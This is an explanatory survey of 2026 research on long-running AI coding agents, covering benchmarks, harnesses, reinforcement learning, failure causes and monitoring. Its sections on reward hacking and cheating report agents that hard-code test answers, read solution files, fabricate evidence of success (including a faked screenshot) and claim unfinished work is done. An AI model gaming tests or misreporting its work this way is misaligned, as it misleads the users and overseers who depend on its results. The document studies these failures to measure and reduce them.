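An agent with a horizon of a work week may still fail a particular project of that size. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 projects that they estimate would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. Eight require the agent to rebuild a piece of software or translate it into another programming language, such as rewriting Kubernetes in Rust. Five call for a working copy of a product such as Slack or Excel, five involve machine learning, and two are optimization problems. A person wrote a solution to each project, which shows that all 20 are possible.

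Most projects come with visible checks that the agent can run without limit. The result depends on stricter hidden tests, which number from about a dozen to more than 68,000 per project. For the copy of Slack and three other products, a second AI agent also uses the finished application and grades it, and the lower of the two grades counts.

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each made five attempts at every project, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. All the models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents at the end of 2026 would probably do better.

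Agents had 2 to 10 hours to finish, depending on the project, and nobody told them the limit. Even with 10 hours, an agent would have to work 40 times as fast as a person to finish a 400-hour project.

The average run used 27.2 million tokens, but half of the runs used fewer than 7.6 million and the largest used 877 million. The models wrote about 0.5% of these tokens. Almost all the rest was earlier material that the harness resent with each new query.

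Attempts that used more tokens didn't succeed more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each project by tokens used, the lowest fifth succeeded 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. In Terminus 2, an open-source harness, none of the 71 runs that summarized their history succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the runs that did not. At that rate, about six of the 71 would have succeeded. But struggling agents probably ran for longer and so needed more summaries, in which case the trouble would have led to the summarizing rather than the other way around.

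Many long runs also got stuck. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the success rate was 41.9% in the runs with the least repetition of this kind and 3.2% in those with the most. Repetition may be another symptom of failure rather than a cause, but a harness could detect it automatically and intervene during the run.

To find out why agents failed, Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of 746 failed runs from half of the projects. They set aside 220 in which the software around the agent had crashed or the cause was unclear. The table gives the main cause of failure in the remaining 526.

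| Main cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted code did not work | 219 | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 40 | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its own work poorly | 21 | 4.0% |

The small share for poor checking is misleading, because each run is counted under only one cause. GPT-5.5 also labeled 524 of the 526 runs as failing to validate the work. Desai and colleagues conclude that better testing could plausibly have exposed the fault before the agent submitted its work. That is probably true of code that didn't work, but almost any agent that submits faulty code hasn't tested it enough, so the label adds little to the fact that the run failed. It also doesn't show whether the agent could have fixed the fault after finding it.

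A language model scored all 1,300 runs for suspected reward hacking. In 13.8% of runs, it found at least one action that looked like an attempt to get around the tests, such as reading a solution file. In 132 runs (10.2%), the agent submitted work that contained a deliberate bypass. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5, 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

None of the 132 bypasses earned a passing score. Desai and colleagues had prepared for them, in part by having another agent search each project for ways to cheat before accepting the project. The audit can count only the tricks it detects, which makes the result somewhat less reassuring, so they treat 10.2% as a lower limit.

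### MirrorCode

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026, gives a more favorable picture of how agents perform on long tasks. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original with any input and see the output, and it has the documentation and example tests. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, compression tools and interpreters, which run code written in another language.

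Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if the new version produces exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. It hides about a third of the tests so that an agent cannot just store the expected answers. Scoring takes place on a separate system without the original program, which prevents an agent from submitting a disguised copy. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat if they could, none succeeded.

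By July 2026 the best score was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 achieved that score and that every model still failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

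Epoch AI's best-known example is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that a programmer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, a range that shows how little anyone knows about how long people take on tasks of this size. Assuming a 40-hour week, the model cost between 37 cents and about $3 for each hour of human work. The agent did not strictly solve the task, since the best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, but the failed test was on a rarely used command for editing dates, and a user would hardly notice.

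The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen much of their code during training. Epoch AI looked for signs that models had memorized particular programs. Models succeeded on some programs without such signs and failed on some with them, so memorization does not fully explain the results, though it may have helped.

Opus 4.7 was also tested on SWE-Marathon, where no agent exceeded 30%, although many of the projects in both benchmarks would take a person weeks. The budget is one likely reason for the difference. One of the largest MirrorCode runs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, and the current MirrorCode leaderboard allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. SWE-Marathon limited every run to 10 hours at most.

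The feedback also differs, because an agent that can run the original program can get the right answer for any input it thinks of and never has to guess what the program should do. Few real projects offer anything like this, apart from those that move an old system to a new language. On LoLBench, whose proposals describe a new feature in general terms, the stronger Opus 5 resolved only 14% of the tasks. These benchmarks differ in too many ways to measure the value of feedback, but together they make it doubtful that length alone stops agents.

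### How much the harness adds

When scores rise from one year to the next, both the model and the harness have usually changed. METR's comparison of five models on its old platform, Vivaria, and its new one, Inspect, separates the two effects. The table gives the models' 50% horizons on each platform.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
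| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

Switching between Vivaria and Inspect changed a model's horizon by a factor of about 1.5 at most, and not always in the same direction. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied the horizon by 31 on Vivaria and by 45 on Inspect. At least over this period, better models explain far more of the growth than the choice of platform does.

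A poor harness could reduce performance much more than the table suggests, because both platforms gave the model tools and let it act in a loop. METR also selects a suitable harness for each new model, sometimes Claude Code or Codex, after trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, and it makes adjustments if the agent fails for trivial reasons. Its horizons therefore show what a model can do in a harness that suits it reasonably well.

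In SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues ran four models both in a commercial tool and in Terminus 2, a harness that gives every model the same prompts and tools. The harness greatly changed how the models worked. The median run with GPT-5.5 used 4.8 million tokens in Codex but only 0.4 million in Terminus 2, and Claude Opus 4.7 used 21.9 million in Claude Code and 4.4 million in Terminus 2. Among the failed runs they examined, reward hacking accounted for 24% of GPT-5.5's failures in Codex and 57% in Terminus 2. The model's name alone was a poor guide to the cost of a run or the risk of reward hacking.

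Terminus 2 also wasted more effort. About 32% of its tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call in the same run, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Desai and colleagues examined 83 runs that ran out of time, and 63 of them came from Terminus 2. Repeated calls can be legitimate, since an agent should rerun tests after an edit, but a difference this large suggests that Claude Code helped agents keep track of what they had already done. The difference could also reflect the models, because Terminus 2 ran seven, including several weaker ones that Claude Code did not run.

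On other benchmarks, changing the harness has had at most a moderate effect on how many tasks a model solves. The index that Bhola and colleagues tested raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points. On LoLBench, Opus 5 scored the same with two harnesses but was about three times as fast with Claude Code. A good harness may sometimes improve speed more than success rate.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of searching and testing. Both of METR's platforms let agents search files and run code. In SWE-Marathon, the move from a commercial tool to Terminus 2 changed the prompts, tools and summarizing method, and also increased GPT-5.5's context window from 400,000 tokens to one million. Every agent on MirrorCode had the same command for running the visible tests. Bhola and colleagues isolated one search tool, but not search as a whole. The growth of METR's horizons is even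 weaker evidence, because newer models may know more, reason better and make better use of searching and testing, and the horizon combines all three.

### Training models to use the loop

A harness can give a model a command for running tests, but the model has to decide when to run it and how to respond to the result. Developers teach this largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Tests suit this training because a computer can run them millions of times without a person reading the code.

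In one common version, the model makes several attempts at the same task in a harness. Each attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The training program then compares each reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

It adjusts the model to make the text from attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the text from attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so $A_i$ is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure.

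In the billing example, the model fails if it stops at the first edit and succeeds if it runs the tests and edits again. The reward depends only on the final code, but successful attempts contain more test runs and more careful reading of logs, so training makes these habits more common. Over many tasks, a model can also learn this way to search again after a poor result or undo an edit that made things worse.

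The method works less well as tasks get longer. If a model completes a project only 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing a success. In the other 92% of groups, every attempt gets a reward of zero, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from hours of work. Successes are also hard to learn from, because one reward applies to hundreds of steps, including useless ones. Developers can reward the share of tests that pass, which gives the model more to learn from, but it may then learn to pass the easy tests and neglect the hard ones.

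Training on tests also rewards any trick that passes them. If a model sometimes succeeds by storing the expected answers in its code, training makes that trick more likely, along with legitimate methods. Desai and colleagues cite research in which models exploited flaws in their instructions or scoring more often after reinforcement learning. This effect may be one source of the bypasses in SWE-Marathon, although the large differences between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 suggest that a developer's training choices matter a great deal.

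There is some indirect evidence that this training is behind the recent progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, and suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. But the test had only about a year of results from before models began to reason at length, so the analysis might have missed a real speed-up.

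A strong model may need only a simple harness if it learned to use the loop during training. Epoch AI's harness for MirrorCode offers little more than a command line, a text editor, compaction and a command for running tests, yet Opus 4.7 worked in it for 14 hours and rebuilt nearly all of gotree. Unlike Agentless, a 2024 system, the harness did not prescribe the order of steps. Comparing two models in the same simple harness therefore partly measures how well each has learned to search and test, which makes it even harder to separate the model's contribution from the loop's.

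The same reasoning may explain the weak results on METR's open-ended tasks. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. A developer can score a million attempts at a date function overnight, but someone has to judge whether each design for a new AI evaluation is useful, as METR's researchers did by hand.

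## How errors arise and why agents fail to correct them

Code that did not work was the largest category of failure in SWE-Marathon, but this category describes only how a run ended, and the mistake behind it may have come hours earlier. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks step by step to find out when runs go wrong. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses, and 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the failures, and two people then read the full record of each failed run and decided every label.

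### When a run goes wrong

In each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error, which in hindsight led to the failure; lock-in, after which the agent never recovered; and the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at step 12 and the first visible sign at step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, it ran a command meant to find the repository and move into its folder. The command left the agent where it was and printed nothing, and the agent took the lack of output as success. By step 6, it had settled on the wrong folder. It then wrote the site's pages there without an error, since files can be created in any folder. Git reported that there was no repository there only at step 23, when the agent tried to add the finished site to a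 commit.

Zhao and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that no correction followed, not that correction was impossible. The agent in this example could presumably have moved its pages into the repository at step 23. Still, agents that did not correct themselves quickly seldom did so later. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, although the gap was three steps or more for 44% of the errors.

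In a typical failed run, the decisive error falls in the first quarter, partly because the agent keeps working for so long after making it. Agents that operate graphical programs also tend to continue long after a mistake. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), their bad decisions went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% were noticed only at the last step.

The step numbers in *Failure as a Process* are a poor guide to when a day-long run will go wrong. A 27-step run is much shorter than a job of many hours, and Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that timed out or crashed, which may be more common on long jobs. All seven models in the study also date from 2025.

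### False premises and missing knowledge

The annotators also assigned a cause to each decisive error.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| False premise: acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Missing knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Carrying out a reasonable plan incorrectly | 8.8% |
| An obstacle outside the agent's control | 8.8% |
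| Misreading a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that in 58% of failed runs the agent misused information that was available to it. This was the largest category of failure in all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares ranging from 44% to 80%.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted on a false premise when it had to create a shared folder in a particular place. It began its command with "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights, but the system could not find sudo. The error meant only that the program was not installed, but the agent decided that it lacked permission and built the folder somewhere else, with all the right access rules. Its second command had already created the folder in the right place. The new sudo error came from the next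 instruction on the same line, which ran only because the folder had been created.

This could also count as missing knowledge, since an expert would have known what the message meant. The annotators usually agreed on the cause, which shows that they applied the definitions consistently, but the definitions may still overlap. The distinction matters because a quick check can expose a false premise, whereas an agent that lacks the relevant knowledge may not know what to check.

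Some of an agent's wrong beliefs are about the program's design, and a quick check is less likely to help with these. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. All the agents failed on 12 tasks that required changing at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. In 10 of the 12 tasks, the main problem was misjudging where in the program's design the repair belonged or how far it should go.

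In one of these tasks, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution on high-density screens. Each time a user saved and reloaded the figure, the resolution doubled again. The agent edited four files to try to stop the doubling. The developers kept the doubling and changed three lines so that the library saved the original resolution.

### How recovery differs from failure

A run can succeed despite mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, at 74% and 72%. But agents acted on a signal before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

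This contrast probably exaggerates how often agents ignore warnings. A run that ignores a serious error will usually fail, so few such runs can appear among the successes. The 37% also includes only responses before lock-in, and in failed runs the first visible sign tended to come after lock-in, so some of those agents had nothing to respond to in time.

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts at recovery took 12. The table shows what agents mainly did after lock-in.

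| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Stopping quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

An agent that repairs the wrong problem has noticed a fault but misdiagnosed it. In the billing program, it might repeatedly rewrite the reminder code when the bug is in the date function. Each repair looks plausible, which may be why this behavior wastes the most steps. Fabrication was usually a response to failure rather than its cause, since 84% of it began at or after lock-in.

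The length of a run is an unreliable sign of failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that for each of their 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But agents take more steps on hard tasks whether or not they succeed. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, with an average of 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

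The same-task comparison can also mislead, because stronger agents may both work more thoroughly and succeed more often. A user watching one agent on one task can't tell from the step count alone whether it is stuck or being careful.

### Losing a correct repair

An agent can also fail after it has found the right code. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 runs with the developers' own repairs. When the five stronger models failed on SWE-bench Verified using the SWE-agent harness, they had edited at least half of the right functions in 65% to 69% of cases, so finding the code was evidently not their main difficulty on these tasks.

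That result does not hold on PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages. There, the same models had reached and edited the right functions in only 21% to 33% of their failures. More often, they never opened the right files or never read the right functions. This is closer to the result on LoLBench, where the largest share of failures was attributed to problems locating code.

Kim and colleagues classified 914 of the SWE-bench failures in which the agent had edited the right functions. They labeled 40% as coherence collapse, meaning that the agent abandoned or damaged its own progress. In most of these runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times and kept none of those edits. In 97 runs, the agent wrote code resembling the developers' fix, though often only loosely, and later overwrote it. In five of those runs, the overwritten code was identical to the developers'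 fix.

Repeated editing without progress was more common in longer runs, partly because the definition requires three edits and a short run has less room for them. Overwriting a nearly correct repair was equally common in short and long runs, so it is unlikely to be caused mainly by the agent losing context as the prompt fills.

Newer models still break code they have already repaired correctly, though not often. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step and later ran the hidden tests on each version. When GPT-6 Luna reached a correct repair, it kept the repair to the end in 88% of runs, broke it and fixed it again in 8%, and ended with broken code in 4%. Across the settings they analyzed, which included older and smaller models, 1% to 8% of such runs ended with broken code.

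Kim and colleagues propose saving a version of the code once it passes the existing tests, so that later edits cannot destroy it. When they resubmitted the five identical repairs, all five passed the full tests. But they had found those repairs by comparing them with the developers' answer, which a working agent does not have. Figures from Cim and colleagues also suggest the benefit would be limited, since even stopping every run at the best moment would have rescued at most 8% of the runs that had reached a correct repair.

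If agents always stopped as soon as their code was correct, this would do more to shorten runs than to prevent failures. In the successful runs, agents typically took between a third and 60% of their steps after the code was correct, and spent most of those steps on testing. Some of that testing is necessary, because an agent cannot see the hidden tests and has to decide for itself whether it has finished.

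### Mistakes that carry over to the next request

If an agent submits a mistake without noticing it, its next piece of work starts from faulty code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* with 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent received each request in a new conversation and worked on the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests scored every request, but the agent never learned the results. The study tested ten models, all from 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

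Agents completed 95% of requests when they started from the developers' code, but when they had to build on their own work, only 51% of chains of requests ended with every test passing. Some gap is to be expected, because an agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 20 independent requests would complete all 20 only 36% of the time. In the experiment, about 40% of chains had no failures, and about 11% had at least one but recovered by the end.

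Chains of requests with no failures so far had roughly the same chance of a first failure at each new request, about 3% to 6%, whether early or late in the chain. In *Failure as a Process*, decisive errors came early within a task. But an agent makes new assumptions with every request, so the risk probably continues throughout a long project.

In a more informative comparison, agents attempted the same request twice, once on the developers' code and once on code containing an undetected mistake from the previous request. The table shows how often they failed the tests for the new request in each case.

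| Model | Failure on the developers' code | Failure after an undetected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are too large to be. When an agent's earlier code had passed the hidden tests, agents building on it did only one percentage point worse on average than when building on human code. The trouble therefore seems to come more from mistakes in agents' code than from its general quality. This helps explain why agents in ChainSWE fixed fewer bugs when working on top of their own changes.

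Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to agents testing the code they had written rather than the behavior the request described.

The most common first failure in a chain was a regression. In one chain, GPT-5.6 saw from the project's history that the feature it had to extend was brand new, and concluded that there was no earlier behavior to preserve. But the model had built the feature itself for an earlier request, in a conversation it could no longer see. Its redesign broke two of the tests for that request.

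This is a false premise similar to those in *Failure as a Process*, but it is hard to say how common such errors are in the newer models. AI judges assigned the causes of failure in this study. The first judge put unverified assumptions in a group of minor causes that together made up 4% of failures, but in the final labels, unverified assumptions alone accounted for 19%. A second judge attributed about a sixth of all failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it.

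Newer models make fewer mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, completed 39% of chains, and Claude Opus 5.5, from September, completed 67%. But models are still weak at noticing mistakes later. Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again. As in the older results, agents in 2026 seldom found an error unless something brought it to their attention, the finding that matters most for long tasks.

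### Checking assumptions early

Zhao and colleagues recommend that agents check critical assumptions before planning around them. In the website example, one command to print the current folder would have exposed the mistake at step 3. But none of these studies tested a rule requiring such checks.

The nearest evidence comes from Mehtiyev and Assunção, who found that agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks. Agents that spent more of their steps on testing also tended to do better, although one solved 78% of tasks with almost no testing. These are correlations across 19 agents ranging from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and they may arise because newer models both read more and write better code.

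Early checks should work best on plain facts, such as which folder the agent is in or whether a program is installed. They help less when the agent has misread the request. The tests an agent writes for itself have the same weakness, which is probably why passing tests predicted so little in the chains.

Asking another model to review the work does not solve the problem either. When Cuadron and Gupta had their ten models judge finished code, they were right 53% of the time. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

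### Limiting repairs and starting again

Successful recoveries are short, with a median of five steps, so Zhao and colleagues suggest capping the effort an agent puts into each attempt. The cap would have to be well above the median, because a five-step limit could cut off nearly half of the recoveries that eventually succeed.

Cuadron and Gupta offer a better guide to how many repair attempts to allow. After each failed attempt, they told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only that verification had failed. The models repaired about 30% of their failed requests after one message and 54% to 59% after eight, but no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points. Telling the models once which tests had failed repaired about as many requests as three rounds of the bare message. So after a few failed repairs, giving the model new information helps more than having it try again without any.

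Restarting an unpromising run from scratch is usually worse than letting it continue. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded runs to simulate a policy of stopping unpromising runs after 20,000 tokens and replacing them. With the same total token limit, letting the original run continue solved more tasks at lower cost in 216 of 224 settings. The restarted agent had to repeat its exploration with fewer tokens left.

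The policy's choice of which runs to stop was also unreliable. Using the first 20,000 tokens of a run, the predictors were modestly accurate at identifying hard tasks, but they could not separate good attempts from bad ones at the same task. This is compatible with the finding that decisive errors come early, because a person who has the complete record can recognize a mistake that looked like ordinary work when the agent made it.

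Restarting a failing run can help if the new run can use the earlier edits. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a small model to interrupt runs that looked likely to fail. A new run then started without the old conversation but could inspect the old edits and choose whether to apply them. With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised success on SWE-bench Verified tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the edits gave 66.8%. The method used extra tokens, and for this result it was tuned to interrupt about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded without a restart.

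### Monitoring from outside

A monitor could alert an agent to an error it has missed, if the monitor detects the error in time. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read partial records of runs and judge whether each run had passed lock-in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than one failure in ten before lock-in.

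A monitor with such limited ability to predict failure can still save money. *StopLoss* (2026) trained a small model to end runs that were likely to fail, while preserving 99% of the successful ones. This cut the cost per solved task by 4.5% on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 31% on the more expensive SWE-bench Pro tasks, but it left the tasks in the ended runs unsolved.

To raise the success rate, an intervention has to rescue more runs than it ruins. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express this as

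$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the success rate, $p$ is the failure rate without intervention, $r$ is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and $d$ is the share of successful runs that it ruins. In one of their experiments, on questions that required several facts, warnings and forced retries cut one model's success by about 26 percentage points. Yet the monitor was accurate: given one failing and one successful example, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. These were not coding tasks, so the size of the loss may not carry over.

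Coding agents can also mishandle good advice. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) examined tasks that an agent had solved alone but failed with a monitor's help. In nearly all of them, the advice was correct and the agent did not follow it properly. Warnings worked better in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), where telling agents that they were repeating cycles of actions cut those cycles by over 90% and improved success rates. But that experiment reran only tasks on which the first run had gone badly, so the second run might have looked better even without warnings.

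Feedback on finished work seems safer. Cuadron and Gupta told agents "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one repair. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. After a successful repair, agents failed the next request no more often than if the mistake had never happened. With repairs, however, the share of chains in which a working test broke also rose by 3 to 9 points.

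A single false alarm rarely did damage. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left it working. But the formula shows that the damage can add up. Suppose 5% of requests fail and a message leads to a fix for 30% of those, which raises the success rate by 1.5 percentage points. If the checker also rejects half of the correct work and 2% of those rejections break something, the success rate falls by about 0.95 points, which is most of the gain. Cuadron and Gupta observed much the same when they rejected every other correct submission.

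Cuadron and Gupta's correct verdicts came from hidden tests, which ordinary projects do not have. They suggest that users try each feature before asking for the next one and report what they see, since people can often tell that a program is wrong without knowing why.

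## When the tests pass but the task is not done

Tests usually check only a few of the situations a request covers, so an agent that works until its tests pass can stop well short of what the user wanted. When Cuadron and Gupta studied chains of requests, passing tests hardly lowered the chance of a hidden failure.

Tests can pass on an unfinished task because the agent made an honest mistake that they missed, or because it gamed them. An agent can also claim to have done work it didn't do, whether or not the tests pass. These failures need different remedies.

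### A function that passes its tests

Suppose the billing program's owner asks for monthly payments. Customers should pay on the day of the month they signed up, or on the last day of any month that is too short. The agent writes this Python function:

```python
import calendar

def next_payment(year, month, day):
    month += 1
    if month == 13:
        year, month = year + 1, 1
    last_day = calendar.monthrange(year, month)[1]
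    return year, month, min(day, last_day)
```

The function moves to the next month, starts a new year after December, and looks up the length of the month so that it never returns 31 April. It passes both visible tests, which check that the payment after 15 December 2026 falls on 15 January 2027 and that the payment after 31 January 2027 falls on 28 February.

A hidden test follows a customer who signed up on 31 January and should pay on 28 February and then on 31 March. Given 28 February, the function returns 28 March, and the customer will pay on the 28th from then on. No change inside the function can fix this, because "28 February" doesn't show whether the customer signed up on the 28th or the 31st. The program has to store the sign-up day separately.

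An agent could easily make that mistake in good faith. An agent gaming the tests might instead hard-code the expected answers for the two tested dates, leaving the function useless for every other date. Both functions would get the same score on the visible tests.

The agent might also misreport what it checked, even if the code is right. For example, it might write the function above, run only the two tests, and tell the owner that it had checked a full year of payments for every sign-up day.

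### How far visible scores overstate the work

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the difference between visible and hidden results on 30 tasks. In each task, an agent writes a whole program from a specification. The smallest is a parser for JSON files, which takes about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, and the largest is the core of an operating system, at about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check features one at a time. The hidden tests combine features, as the two-month payment test does, without adding requirements to the specification. The gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

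$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source harness with several other models. Nearly all of them scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, though it was not zero for any of them.

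The gap also grew with the size of the program, by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code according to the paper's abstract. The main text gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. At that rate, this level would rise by about 50 points between the smallest task and the largest. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

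The benchmark's design may account for part of this increase. Short tasks come with 53 visible tests on average and long tasks with 54, but the long programs are about nine times the size, so they have one test for roughly every 840 lines instead of every 96. Tests probably fail to keep pace with code in many real projects too, but a team that added tests as its code grew might see a smaller increase.

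Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", but most of it seems to come from ordinary mistakes. When they read the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not in combination. One agent wrote a database with separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping code could not find columns that came from the joined tables.

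The clearest case of gaming the tests came from a task to build a C compiler. The agent submitted a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software directing the run kept the version with the higher visible score, so it chose the table over the compiler.

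Another C compiler shows how a large gap between visible and hidden test results can arise without cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler's 186,000 lines under human supervision, and the compiler passes a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that it accepted when it should have rejected them. The suite that guided its development contained only valid programs, so no failing test alerted the agent or its supervisors to the problem.

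The hidden tests are also harder, since building features that work together takes more skill than building them one by one. To see whether missing information explained the gap between visible and hidden scores, Zhao and colleagues showed agents some of the tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. SpecBench is therefore good evidence that visible scores overstate how much of a large program works, but it doesn't measure how often agents cheat.

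### Cheating on the longest tasks

METR examined runs that appeared to have succeeded and reported in May 2026 that in at least 16% of those on tasks longer than eight hours, the agent had "hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated" (*Progress Report*, 2026). Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* gives examples from METR's wider collection of 44 incidents. In one, an agent faked a screenshot of a web application and presented it as evidence that the work was done.

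The 16% is a share of apparent successes, not of all runs. If an agent appears to finish 50 of 100 long tasks, at least eight of those results don't count, so its true success rate is at most 42%.

Cheating can distort a time horizon much more than that. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted the flagged runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

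Evaluators may also disagree about what counts as cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes Cursor's audit of 731 Claude Opus 4.8 runs on SWE-bench Pro. A model reviewed the runs and classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A programmer would usually be right to use an existing fix, but on a benchmark, doing so gives little evidence of whether the agent could have repaired a bug that nobody had fixed before.

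Longer tasks are likely to cause more trouble. A program with 10 features has 45 possible pairs, and one with 50 has 1,225, so a test suite that grows in proportion to the number of features covers a shrinking share of their possible interactions. Long runs also produce more code than anyone is likely to read, and they give an agent more chances to get stuck. In *Failure as a Process*, fabricated claims of success mostly came after an error from which the agent never recovered.

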